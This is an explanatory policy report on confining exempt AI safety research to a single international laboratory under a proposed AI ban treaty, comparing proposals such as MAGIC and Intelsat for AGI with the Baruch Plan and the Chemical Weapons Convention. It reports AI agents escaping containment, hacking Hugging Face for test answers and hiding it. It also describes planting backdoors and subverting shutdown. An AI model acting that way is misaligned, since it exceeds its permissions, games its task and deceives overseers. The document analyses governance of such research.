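# Confining Exempt Dangerous AI Research to a Single International Laboratory

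## What research would an AI ban exempt, and why put it in one place?

A proposed international treaty banning dangerous AI development would require states to stop building AI systems more capable than today's, at least until researchers know how to control such systems. No such treaty is in force. Supporters worry most about artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, which they fear could escape human control and cause human extinction.

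A ban on dangerous AI research would also cover some safety research. Scientists who want to learn how an AI system comes to deceive its makers may have to build one that does, and a team that wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack has to let it try. A treaty would probably permit some of this work as *exempt research*, meaning research allowed for safety or defence that the ban would otherwise cover. The exemption would also be an obvious way to cheat, since a state could call a forbidden project a safety study. One possible remedy is to allow exempt research only in a single laboratory, at one site, controlled by many states.

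### How a treaty could restrict AI

A draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, shows in detail how the rules might work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (November 2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that other states would join. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

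The core of the draft is a limit on training. To train a model is to adjust its *model weights*, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour and that are enough to run a copy of it. The draft measures training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, training needs prior approval and stays under monitoring.
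- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the treaty.

Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. Large developers passed both marks some time ago. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft reports about 30 models above 10^25 as of 2025. The treaty would therefore rule out training any new *frontier model* (one at or near the most capable level of its time) with current methods.

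Limits on computation alone would not work for long, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the requirement falls threefold each year. A system that takes 10^24 FLOP today would then take 10^22 in a little over four years, the level below which training is not monitored. Article VIII of the draft therefore also restricts research. It covers new training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored sites, and work on better AI chips. An international organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, would sort this research into two classes. States would have to monitor *controlled* research and let the body review it. They would have to prevent *banned* research altogether, and could not fund, teach or publish it.

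*Article VIII*, a version of the same clause on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draws the line elsewhere. It restricts any improvement to frontier training methods that would raise capabilities or efficiency, along with all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The MIRI report restricts only research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or undermine verification, the means by which states check that others are keeping to the agreement. A safety team whose new training method happened to make models slightly better would need an exemption under the website's version but might not under the report's.

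Article IV of the MIRI draft lets the technical body exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General deems safe, though either the United States or China could veto the decision. An exemption can allow a training run above 10^24 FLOP under the body's oversight, so a safety project could train a larger model than the treaty otherwise allows.

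The clause is in the article on training, and Article VIII has no matching exception for banned research. A safety project that depended on a banned method would therefore have to wait for the technical body to reclassify the method as controlled. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP are also limited to techniques on an approved list, which would not yet include a new technique for making models safer.

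### The research that would need an exemption

Scher and colleagues want the halt to end one day. One possible condition they name for lifting it is that alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) has built a record, over years, of solving the problems it takes on. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a survey of conditions for relaxing such limits, likewise treats the way out as part of the design. A ban that also stopped safety research would prevent the progress that could allow it to end. It would also waste a benefit of slowing down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of models before the next replaces it, and they learn less about safety at every level of capability.

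Two kinds of safety research come closest to what a treaty would forbid.

*Misalignment research* is the study of AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and it sometimes involves creating such systems on purpose. For example, a team might train a model to write secure code except when the prompt mentions a certain year, when it inserts a security flaw. The team then applies standard safety training and checks whether this removes the behavior or only makes it harder to detect. Creating the model on purpose means researchers don't have to wait for a misaligned one to arise by accident, and they know exactly which behavior they planted.

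*Dangerous-capability research* measures or draws out an AI system's ability to cause severe harm, for example in hacking or biology. A team might put a model in a replica of a company's network and see how far it can break in without help. The testers may give the model better tools or train it further on the task, because a test with poor tools and vague instructions can show only that it fails under those conditions. *Against racing to AGI* counts such evaluations as part of the risk assessment that takes up much of AI safety research.

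Even a very strict ban would require some of this work. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would create a federal agency to monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of traits such as subverting shutdown commands. Its staff would need to know how to find those traits, and probably how to provoke them.

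### Why it resembles what the treaty forbids

An inspector who visits a laboratory cannot reliably tell exempt research from prohibited development by looking at its people, chips, code or results.

The exempt research requires the same people as the banned research, since someone who can train a model to deceive has most of the skills needed to train a more capable one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, and it includes those whose legitimate work resembles restricted research among the people who need watching.

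Monitoring chips reveals little about small-scale research. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett, which found that developers had arrived at about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. The MIRI draft requires monitoring only for clusters larger than sixteen H100s, so much of the research that advances AI could go unmonitored, in the same rooms and on the same machines as a modest safety experiment. At larger scale, instruments that track power draw or memory use might distinguish training a model from running one, but that would not separate a misalignment experiment from a forbidden project, because both involve training.

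Misalignment experiments are hard to identify from their code because they can use an ordinary training program with different data or a different reward. Scher suggests that AI reviewers could screen a laboratory's software and flag any novel training algorithms. But they would also flag a new algorithm for training deception out of a model.

Results are the hardest part, because with them the problem remains even when everyone is honest. Suppose a safety team traces a model's skill at hacking to a particular kind of training data. The team can leave that data out of its next model, but anyone who reads the finding can use the same kind of data to make a model better at hacking. Tests pose the same problem. Scher and colleagues note that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better on some critical evaluation. The search for hidden abilities can therefore increase what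 a model does in practice without any further training. Scher, writing about advance review of research plans, calls the downstream effects of research inherently difficult to predict.

Tests can also do damage directly. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents, AI systems that act on their own, escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to the assignment their supervisors had set, and tried to hide what they were doing. One incident isn't enough to estimate how often such tests go wrong, but it shows that experiments meant to improve safety can still be dangerous.

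If a university group used well-known methods to build a small deceptive model, it would probably stay below 10^22 FLOP and bring superintelligence no closer, and the MIRI draft would not restrict it. The exemption matters for experiments that are large, use new methods or probe the most capable models. This makes it hard to decide which research to confine to a single facility. If a treaty defined the category narrowly, small experiments would remain scattered across the world, and inspectors would still have to tell honest ones from dishonest ones. If it defined the category broadly, the facility would have to house much of an academic field, including work that a well-funded university laboratory can do today on its own cluster.

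### Licences, foreign staff or a single facility

States could license exempt research, so that laboratories in each country would continue it with an authority approving their projects. Scher describes the likely tools, including advance registration of research plans and review of results before publication. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes a similar aim of oversight that stops dangerous research while leaving room for beneficial work, and adds surveillance of researchers' computers. Licensing disrupts existing science least, but the authority has to judge a project largely from the applicant's own description and forecast effects that the applicant may not foresee either.

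Another approach is to place foreign staff inside national laboratories to watch the daily work. *Article IX* of If Anyone Builds It would station auditors from an international agency in high-risk organisations, including in projects that are hard to tell apart from restricted research. The MIRI report would instead use auditors from the United States and China. But an auditor who understands the work well enough to judge it also learns what the laboratory has learned, and a rival government may value that knowledge for reasons unrelated to compliance.

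The most drastic option is a *single facility*, one laboratory at one site under multinational control. Scientists from the member states would do exempt research there together, on the facility's own chips. No national laboratory could get a licence.

The MIRI draft is a licensing scheme. Projects stay in the countries where they began, and the technical body grants exemptions case by case. As an added safeguard, a training run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present. Article XIII comes nearest to a central laboratory, since it lets the technical body's own officials test declared models at the body's facilities or at monitored data centres. Those tests are meant to keep the treaty's limits up to date, and the draft does not confine safety research to the sites where they are run. Scher and colleagues do mention a joint global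 AI project among the alternatives to a halt, but they reject it, arguing that nobody, including international bodies, yet knows how to align advanced AI. That objection applies to building advanced AI jointly and leaves open where exempt research should happen during a halt.

The phrase "one facility" combines two ideas that a treaty could adopt separately. *Exclusivity* means that exempt research is illegal outside the designated facility. *Co-location* means that the researchers, chips and dangerous models are in the same place. States could have co-location without exclusivity by building a joint laboratory while letting their national laboratories continue similar work. They could have exclusivity without co-location by giving one multinational organisation the sole right to do exempt research, at sites on several continents.

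The distinction matters because giving one organisation a monopoly on the research has different advantages from putting the work at a single site. The monopoly helps inspectors, and would help them about as much if the organisation had three buildings. Daily contact between scientists requires a shared site but not a monopoly. Physical security requires both, since a well-guarded laboratory protects little if other laboratories hold copies of the same model weights.

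Supporters of a single facility can claim four benefits. Inspectors who found dangerous research anywhere else would not need to argue about its purpose, because its location alone would make it a violation. Researchers could share findings too dangerous to publish with colleagues at the lab and avoid duplicating work. Guards and security engineers would have only one site to defend. Rival states would each have their own people inside, which could reassure them that nobody was gaining a secret lead.

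There are also objections to using a single laboratory. It would not make a government reveal a *hidden programme*, meaning prohibited work at a site not declared to inspectors. Research could slow down because every project would share one queue for computing time and one management would decide which ideas to test. Thieves or saboteurs would know where to go, and might already be on the staff. The *host state*, the country where the laboratory is located, could seize it, and other powers might refuse to give up their own defensive research because of that risk. A small number of sites might provide most of the same benefits without depending on one building and one host.

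## Who has proposed a single international laboratory, and how would it work?

Researchers have proposed joint international AI laboratories since at least 2019, and most wanted them to build advanced AI. A laboratory only for exempt research would be narrower, and its members would not expect it to produce a powerful AI. None of the main proposals confines only exempt research to a single site, but negotiators could reuse parts of several.

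The proposals differ in what the laboratory may do, whether the same work is illegal elsewhere, how many sites there are, and who belongs. Their names are a poor guide to these differences. Many people call their plan a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund together. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage sets out his own version and points out that such a project could either absorb existing AI development or run alongside it. Those are very different plans, and he wonders whether to keep using the term.

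### A monopoly on advanced AI

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who later chaired the UK's AI Safety Institute, made an early case for a secure joint project in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an April 2023 essay in the Financial Times. He described an "Island", a heavily guarded facility cut off from outside networks, where experts would try to build superhuman AI. All other attempts to build it would be illegal. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, reports that he also wanted to take the profit motive out of the research.

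Six months after the Island proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) set out a similar idea in more detail. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but it usually means AI that matches or outperforms people at most economically valuable work. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop AGI. The paper describes the consortium as exclusive, focused on safety, highly secure and collective.

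The argument for exclusivity is that an AI system might become dangerous during training, before regulators would test a company's finished model. Someone therefore has to watch the training and be able to stop it. Hausenloy and colleagues think this requires all advanced training to take place in one central facility, with a moratorium everywhere else.

Outside MAGIC, the legal limit on a training run would be 10^24 FLOP. That was strict even in 2023, since OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 with about 20 times as much compute (about 2 × 10^25 FLOP), according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). MAGIC's scientists would start with models at about GPT-4's level. Scher and colleagues chose the same limit for the MIRI draft in 2025, but gave no institution a standing right to exceed it.

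Hausenloy and colleagues also suggest a lower threshold, above which national authorities would require reports and audits. Cloud-computing companies, which already track the size of their customers' training runs, would block any run above the ceiling. Member states would check one another's enforcement and deny advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that did not join. As researchers found ways to train good models with less computation, MAGIC would lower the ceiling.

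All of these rules depend on the size of a training run, not its purpose. Hausenloy and colleagues expect safety researchers outside MAGIC to keep working on problems such as interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and mathematical proofs that a system will stay within set bounds. MAGIC would therefore confine large projects of every kind but, like the MIRI draft, leave most small misalignment experiments where they are. Negotiators who wanted those experiments inside the facility too would need a separate rule defining which kinds of experiments are dangerous.

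Inside the facility, scientists would first try to reproduce existing capabilities in systems that people can understand and whose limits can be proved. They would move on to more capable systems only after that, and slowly. If they could not prove a system safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence yet for such designs. An exempt-research laboratory could follow the early steps of this programme without committing to the last, AGI.

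The security measures resemble those of a nuclear weapons programme. Sensitive computers would be *air-gapped*, or physically disconnected from outside networks. Guards, cameras and biometric locks would control entry. Staff would pass background checks, accept "lifestyle monitoring" and face prison for leaking secrets, and non-compete clauses would bar them from similar work after they left. They would also work in separate compartments, so that no single person could leak everything. This would undercut one reason for a shared laboratory, since scientists in the same building could not freely share their findings. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a country like Singapore as a possible host, which has technical expertise, a stable government and good relations with both the United States and China.

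MAGIC would vet its results before sharing them with anyone outside, including researchers in member states. For example, its scientists might learn to get GPT-4's abilities from a much smaller model, which might be easier to understand and control. But a company that learned the method could apply it to its largest model and get something far more capable. An exempt-research laboratory would need a similar review, and its reviewers would decide how much safety knowledge reached the people running AI systems elsewhere.

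The United States and China might lead the consortium, but any state could join. Every member would observe the moratorium and share the benefits, while a smaller, vetted group did the most sensitive research. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first benefits to be scientific results from specialised systems, such as new medical treatments, followed by profits from general AI. They count on these rewards to attract members, but a laboratory limited to exempt research would have much less to offer.

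Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately set aside political feasibility and the laws that would enforce the moratorium. They suggest only that the United States and a few other countries could start with national moratoria and build a treaty on them. This is a large omission, because without the moratorium MAGIC would be one more AI developer with tight security. They concede that centralisation may slow research, and they would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories instead of a single site.

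### Shared laboratories without a monopoly

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes an AI Safety Project, whose mandate comes closer to exempt research than that of any other proposal. It would be a large collaboration modelled on CERN and on ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France. Its scientists would do only technical safety research. They would measure models' reliability and dangerous capabilities, look for training methods that reduce the risks, and work out how to deploy models safely. The American and British governments would probably start it with AI companies and civil society groups, and more countries would join over time. The proposal does not include a ban, so other laboratories could go on doing the same research.

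Ho and colleagues worry that commercial developers might refuse to lend the project the models it needs, because a visiting researcher could copy the weights, use a model's answers to build an imitation, or learn how to rebuild it. Ho and colleagues also worry that the project would draw safety researchers away from the companies developing new systems. Chatham House raises both objections to a CERN for AI, and adds that some researchers may not want to work at a public body that lags behind industry.

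Under a ban, companies would no longer be training new frontier models, so safety staff would have less reason to stay close to them, and a treaty could oblige companies to hand over the models they already had. The risk of copying would remain. Ho and colleagues suggest limiting each researcher's access. People who test a model can often use an interface that doesn't expose the weights, while those who study its internal workings need the weights but can often use an older model. Limiting access is harder for misalignment research, because retraining a model to misbehave often requires its weights, and the most worrying behaviour may appear only in the newest models.

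Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a similar "CERN for AI Safety" as one of several megaprojects. Others would provide computing power for any large AI project, train frontier models, or apply AI to public goods such as clean energy. Sastry, Heim and colleagues do not recommend any of these outright, and they warn that a CERN for AI could be "one of the most radical expansions of the power of international organizations". In the worst case, an oppressive government might gain control of it.

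They also explain how a joint project could build trust between rivals. Each country would invest a little, see what the others did, and then invest more. A country that had put a large share of its money and chips into the common project would find it harder to hide a second one of similar size. This works best for frontier training, which is very expensive. It would be much less reassuring about research that needs only a few chips, because a country could pay its full share of the laboratory and still afford a secret research group.

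Several other proposals are for joint projects meant mainly to share costs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a partnership of American allies to pay for infrastructure such as a data centre that draws five gigawatts, as much power as the largest nuclear plants produce. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) argues for a partnership of mid-sized economies that could not build frontier models alone. *CERN for AI* (Centre for Future Generations) proposes a European project with one hub for researchers and one to five separate hubs for computing. Countries could use projects like these to try to catch up with the leading companies without banning any research.

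They may not need a single site either. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026), in *Access is Not Safety*, point to distributed training, which lets data centres in different countries work on the same model. Developers have not yet shown the newest techniques at the scale of the largest frontier models. If the techniques succeed at that scale, there will be less technical reason to put all the chips in one place, and supporters of co-location will have to rely on arguments about security and contact between scientists.

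*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposes a laboratory designed more around containment than cost. It compares this laboratory with an "AGI Manhattan Project" in which one country would develop AGI for itself. The proposal draws on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the deadliest pathogens, for its governance and daily procedures. It also considers how to prevent leaks of sensitive research details and how the laboratory should respond if advanced AI development threatens global security. The biosafety comparison suits exempt research well, because scientists keep deadly viruses in these laboratories to learn how to fight them. Staff who had spent years provoking and studying deceptive models might also be the right people to call if one appeared elsewhere.

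Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose a joint laboratory that would make a ban unnecessary. The United States and China would merge two of their best AI developers, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a laboratory called "OpenSeek". Goldstein and Salib worry that in an AI race, a country that fears permanent military inferiority may attack before its rival gets too far ahead. They consider disarmament hopeless because the models that have military uses could also cure diseases and create great wealth, which neither country would give up. But a country can share a model and still use it, and if both countries always had the same best model, neither would gain a decisive advantage.

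A government could share a mediocre model and secretly keep a better one. Goldstein and Salib would try to prevent this by making OpenSeek the best laboratory in the world. It would offer the highest pay and receive both governments' AI investments. Each government could then be confident that the other was not ahead. The laboratory would turn one base model into an American version and a Chinese version, and the two countries would split the computing power for running models roughly equally. No law would stop other laboratories from doing the same work.

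Having the best models is a limited guarantee, because a government with full access to OpenSeek's models and ideas could secretly build a slightly better one from them. Under a ban, the guarantee would disappear. The joint laboratory would not be racing ahead, so a hidden programme would only have to surpass models that were no longer improving. A laboratory for exempt research therefore cannot rely on having the best models and would need an enforceable ban on the same work elsewhere.

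The two governments are also far from any merger. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that in September 2026 they agreed to keep talking about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for incidents.

Some advocates of a slowdown would rather spread development out. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its *AI 2027* scenario, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers envisage a verified slowdown in which several companies in several countries advance cautiously and disclose everything except their model weights, so that outsiders can check their work. MAGIC would instead keep its research isolated and secret.

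### A monopoly on only the most dangerous work

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, has proposed both a broad monopoly and a much narrower one. He describes the broad version in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) and calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the intergovernmental organisation that built a global network of communications satellites. Its aim would be to develop advanced AI for everyone's benefit and to prevent destructive uses. It would hire one or more AI companies, pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and eventually build superintelligence. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but argues that a project with a large lead could slow down or pause at dangerous moments. He says the specifics of his proposal are "almost certainly off-base".

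MacAskill gives more than one version of the rule against outside work. In his summary, members ban all frontier training outside the project. His draft treaty, however, would let a member country train a model above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit, if the organisation approved and could verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. A very large model for designing drugs, for example, would be banned under the summary but could be approved under the draft treaty.

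Intelsat for AGI would have a monopoly, but its data centres would be spread across several founding countries, with half of the computing power in the United States. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries essential to the chip supply: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. Voting rules and shared kill switches would limit American control.

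In a companion note, Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill criticises earlier proposals, including his own, for restricting too much. A ban on all large training runs outside the project would also stop useful systems, such as AI that forecasts crises or helps governments find agreements that benefit both sides. He would give the project a monopoly on a training run only if it met two conditions:

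- The run uses more than a set amount of computation.
- Its aim is an AI that can meaningfully automate machine-learning research, engineering or chip design, or that can produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens.

He singles out the automation of AI research because once AI systems do all the work of improving AI, each generation could produce the next one faster. A system that people can easily control might then be replaced by one they cannot, and a small lead over a rival could become decisive.

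MacAskill describes two ways to enforce the rule. In the first, companies would apply to the project for permission to train large models. The project would grant it if it trusted them, they accepted oversight and they agreed not to improve the automation of AI research. In the second, there would be no permits, but it would be a crime to make a large model that improved the automation of AI research. He considers permits more restrictive but less risky. He thinks enforcing either system is realistic because so few companies can afford training runs of this size. The project could test a model's capabilities at intervals during training, or place its own supervisors inside the company. He argues that the law would not need a perfect definition of the forbidden capabilities, just as fraud is illegal although no statute lists every way to commit it.

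MacAskill's narrower monopoly comes closest to a single facility for exempt research because it depends on the danger of the work as well as its size. MAGIC would reserve every training run above its limit, while MacAskill would reserve only work that leads to particular dangers and leave other AI development, including some very large models, to everyone else. A rule for exempt research could similarly make it legal in only one place to create deceptive models or draw out a model's ability to design pathogens, while scientists elsewhere continued with safer research.

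However, MacAskill's international project would be free to build the dangerous systems and use them, whereas scientists at an exempt-research facility would build such a system, if at all, to learn how it fails and how to control it.

MacAskill's rule would also miss small misalignment experiments. Negotiators could drop his first condition and confine dangerous experiments of any size, but they would lose his main argument about enforcement, which depends on watching only a handful of companies rather than the tens of thousands of researchers in Scher's estimate. The comparison with fraud would also be weaker, because prosecutors can often recover some of the money after a fraud, but someone can copy a dangerous model many times before prosecutors act.

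### The proposals compared

Only Hogarth's Island and MAGIC combine a single site with a ban everywhere else, and both would use that site to build AGI. The last row of the table describes a single facility for exempt research.

| Proposal | What it may do | Is the work illegal elsewhere? | Sites | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hogarth's Island | Build superhuman AI | Yes | One | Not specified |
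| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Develop safe advanced AI, eventually AGI | Yes, above 10^24 FLOP | One, or a network of fewer than ten | Any state that joins the treaty |
| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | Technical safety research only | No | Not specified | Governments, companies and civil society groups |
| CERN for AI (Sastry and colleagues) | Depends on the version, from safety research to frontier training | Not necessarily | One large computing cluster | States, possibly including rivals |
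| European CERN for AI (Centre for Future Generations) | Foundational AI research | No | One research hub, one to five computing hubs | European states and like-minded partners |
| OpenSeek (Goldstein and Salib) | Build the world's best AI models | No | Not specified | United States and China |
| Intelsat for AGI (MacAskill) | Build AGI, then superintelligence | Yes, above 10^27 FLOP without approval | Data centres in several founding countries | Nine founders; others may join |
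| Narrower monopoly (MacAskill) | Large training runs aimed at automating AI research or at catastrophic technology | Yes, for those runs only | Not specified | States in an international project |
| Single facility for exempt research | Misalignment and dangerous-capability research that a treaty would otherwise ban | Yes | One | States that join the treaty |

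## Has dangerous research ever been confined to designated sites?

Governments have never confined AI research to a single laboratory, but they have tried something similar with atomic bombs, chemical weapons and smallpox. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority with the sole right to study atomic explosives. The Soviet Union refused, and the authority was never created. A treaty in force since 1997 requires any member state that makes the deadliest chemical agents to do so mainly at one small, declared facility. Since the end of 1983, only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, have been allowed to keep smallpox virus.

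### The American plan for atomic energy

In January 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson, the US Under Secretary of State, asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory. Their answer, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

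The consultants started with the solution most people had in mind, which was to ban the bomb, let every country develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes, and send inspectors to check. They gave it up after several weeks. A reactor that produces power can also produce plutonium for bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what its owners intended to do with it. A single plant for separating bomb-grade uranium might need 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and perhaps even students, worked. The consultants doubted that talented people would want a job looking for bad faith. Inspectors would also fall behind the science, and they couldn't search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

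The consultants proposed instead an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would own and run the dangerous parts of the industry itself. They called an activity dangerous if it helped to solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into plutonium or uranium-235, and building a weapon from the product. That gave them two lists:

- **Reserved for the Authority:** mining and refining uranium, enriching it, running the reactors and plants that produce plutonium, and research on atomic explosives.
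- **Open to countries and companies, mostly under licence:** the use of radioactive tracers in medicine and science, small research reactors, and power reactors that run on "denatured" fuel, which nobody could use in a bomb without difficult processing.

Barnard and colleagues expected the line between the lists to move as scientists learned more, and wanted the Authority to keep re-examining it. They estimated that a country which diverted the fuel from one of the permitted power reactors might need two or three years to make a few bombs from it.

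Under this plan, a country that opened its own uranium mine would break the law, whatever it meant to do with the ore. The consultants called this a "red light" and argued that a banned operation is far easier to detect than the misuse of a lawful one. Supporters of a single AI facility make the same argument for banning the research everywhere else.

### Why the inspectors would study bombs

Explosives research is the part of the plan that most resembles exempt research. No country could have an atomic bomb, but the Authority's scientists would go on studying how to make one. Nobody else could do that research, though national and private laboratories could still do all other atomic research.

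Barnard and colleagues gave two reasons for continuing the work. First, atomic weapons were new, scientists knew little about what else might be possible, and the consultants thought staying ignorant was itself dangerous. Second, the Authority had to know at least as much as anyone who might try to cheat. If someone discovered that a material other than uranium could fuel a bomb, the Authority should be the first to know, so it could extend the controls in time. The scientists and engineers who did its research would also carry out many of its inspections. When they visited a licensed reactor, they could give its operators technical advice, and the consultants expected such visits to reveal more than formal inspection.

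A similar argument applies to AI. An inspector who has never trained a model to hide its abilities may not recognise the signs that a model is doing so, and the techniques change quickly.

But this argument only supports giving inspectors a laboratory. It does not show that everyone else's should close, because inspectors could keep up with a field in which other people also worked. The consultants based their case for the monopoly on the clear danger signal and on rivalry. They argued that as long as countries competed in dangerous work, each would suspect the others of cheating and so have a reason to cheat first.

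The consultants also wanted outside experts to know about the dangerous work and take part in it, a much more open arrangement than MAGIC's sealed compartments. They hoped that regular contact between the Authority's scientists and those outside it would make it harder for a secret programme to develop unnoticed.

### Plants in many countries

The Authority would have had a monopoly spread over more than one site. In 1946 the three main American atomic sites, Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, were all on American soil, and Barnard and colleagues acknowledged that other countries had only American good intentions to rely on. They did not believe an international guard could hold a plant against the country around it, and said such a guard would be "little more than a token".

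The consultants proposed to protect the plants by spreading them across several countries. If the Authority ran similar plants and kept similar stockpiles in each, a government that seized the ones on its territory would gain no lead, because its rivals could do the same. The consultants wanted the Authority's charter to include a systematic plan for this "strategic balance". They also wanted to keep stocks of bomb material small and make the plants hard for a thief to convert.

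Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's appointed American delegate, presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority's sole right to explosives research and said that its exclusive activities should be distributed throughout the world. He was less confident than the consultants about denatured fuel, and warned that the public overestimated it as a safety measure.

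Baruch's main addition was penalties, which the treaty would fix in advance, for possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a licence. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council could not use their veto to protect a violator. He argued that there would be no time for a long debate, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

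The United States would not stop making bombs or dispose of those it had until the control system was working, and it would release its knowledge in stages. According to the letter that Acheson's committee sent with the original report, the Authority would not need to know how to build a bomb until the last stage, when it took over explosives research. The United States would therefore have handed over the research monopoly last, though it is the part of the plan that matters most as a precedent for AI.

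### The Soviet refusal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days after Baruch with a plan that reversed the order, so that countries would ban atomic weapons first and work out the controls afterwards. He explained his objections in a speech of 14 February 1947, recorded in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947). He said the American plan came from a wish to secure a monopoly for one country. He also said that the United States was still making bombs during the talks, and that some people were using this to put pressure on other states.

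Gromyko also objected to giving up the veto. He agreed that the Council should punish violators, and he was willing to let a control body make some decisions by majority vote. But the UN Charter required the great powers to agree on sanctions, and he thought an exception would treat them as suspects from the start. Three weeks later he attacked international management itself. According to a newspaper report, *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, he told the Council that unlimited control by an international authority would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs.

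The Atomic Energy Commission had already approved the plan at the end of December 1946, with ten members in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. The Americans would not change the order of the steps either. OSTI's *International control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, explains that the United States was rapidly reducing its conventional forces, saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe, and would not give up its bombs without adequate controls.

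Different terms might not have changed the outcome. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and his spies had already obtained secrets from Los Alamos. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables about the talks from Stalin's papers. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that his side appeared to oppose any verification. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov then suggested adding permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposals, and Stalin approved. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

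The plan therefore never tested whether allowing only one institution to do the work would expose cheats. It shows how hard the transition can be, because a country with a lead wants to keep it until the controls work, while its rivals don't want to open their territory to inspectors until the lead is gone.

### One small facility for each state

States have agreed to limit where they make the most dangerous chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons but lets its members make small amounts of the agents for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection. A defence laboratory, for example, may need real nerve agent to test gas masks or detectors.

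The strictest rules cover the chemicals listed in Schedule 1, which include the nerve agent sarin. A Schedule 1 chemical typically has a history as a weapon, or is toxic enough to become one, and has little or no permitted use, according to the treaty criteria in *Annexure on Chemicals*, published by NACWC, India's authority for the convention.

Part VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* limits each state to one tonne of these chemicals in total. A state may not hold more than that at any time or acquire more than that in a year. As a rule it has to do all its production at a "single small-scale facility", but there are exceptions for smaller amounts:

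| Where a state makes the chemicals | Permitted purposes | Limit | Declared and inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | Research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective | The national total of one tonne | Yes |
| One additional facility | Protective | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical and pharmaceutical | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg a year each | Yes |
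| Other laboratories | Research, medical and pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g a year each | No |

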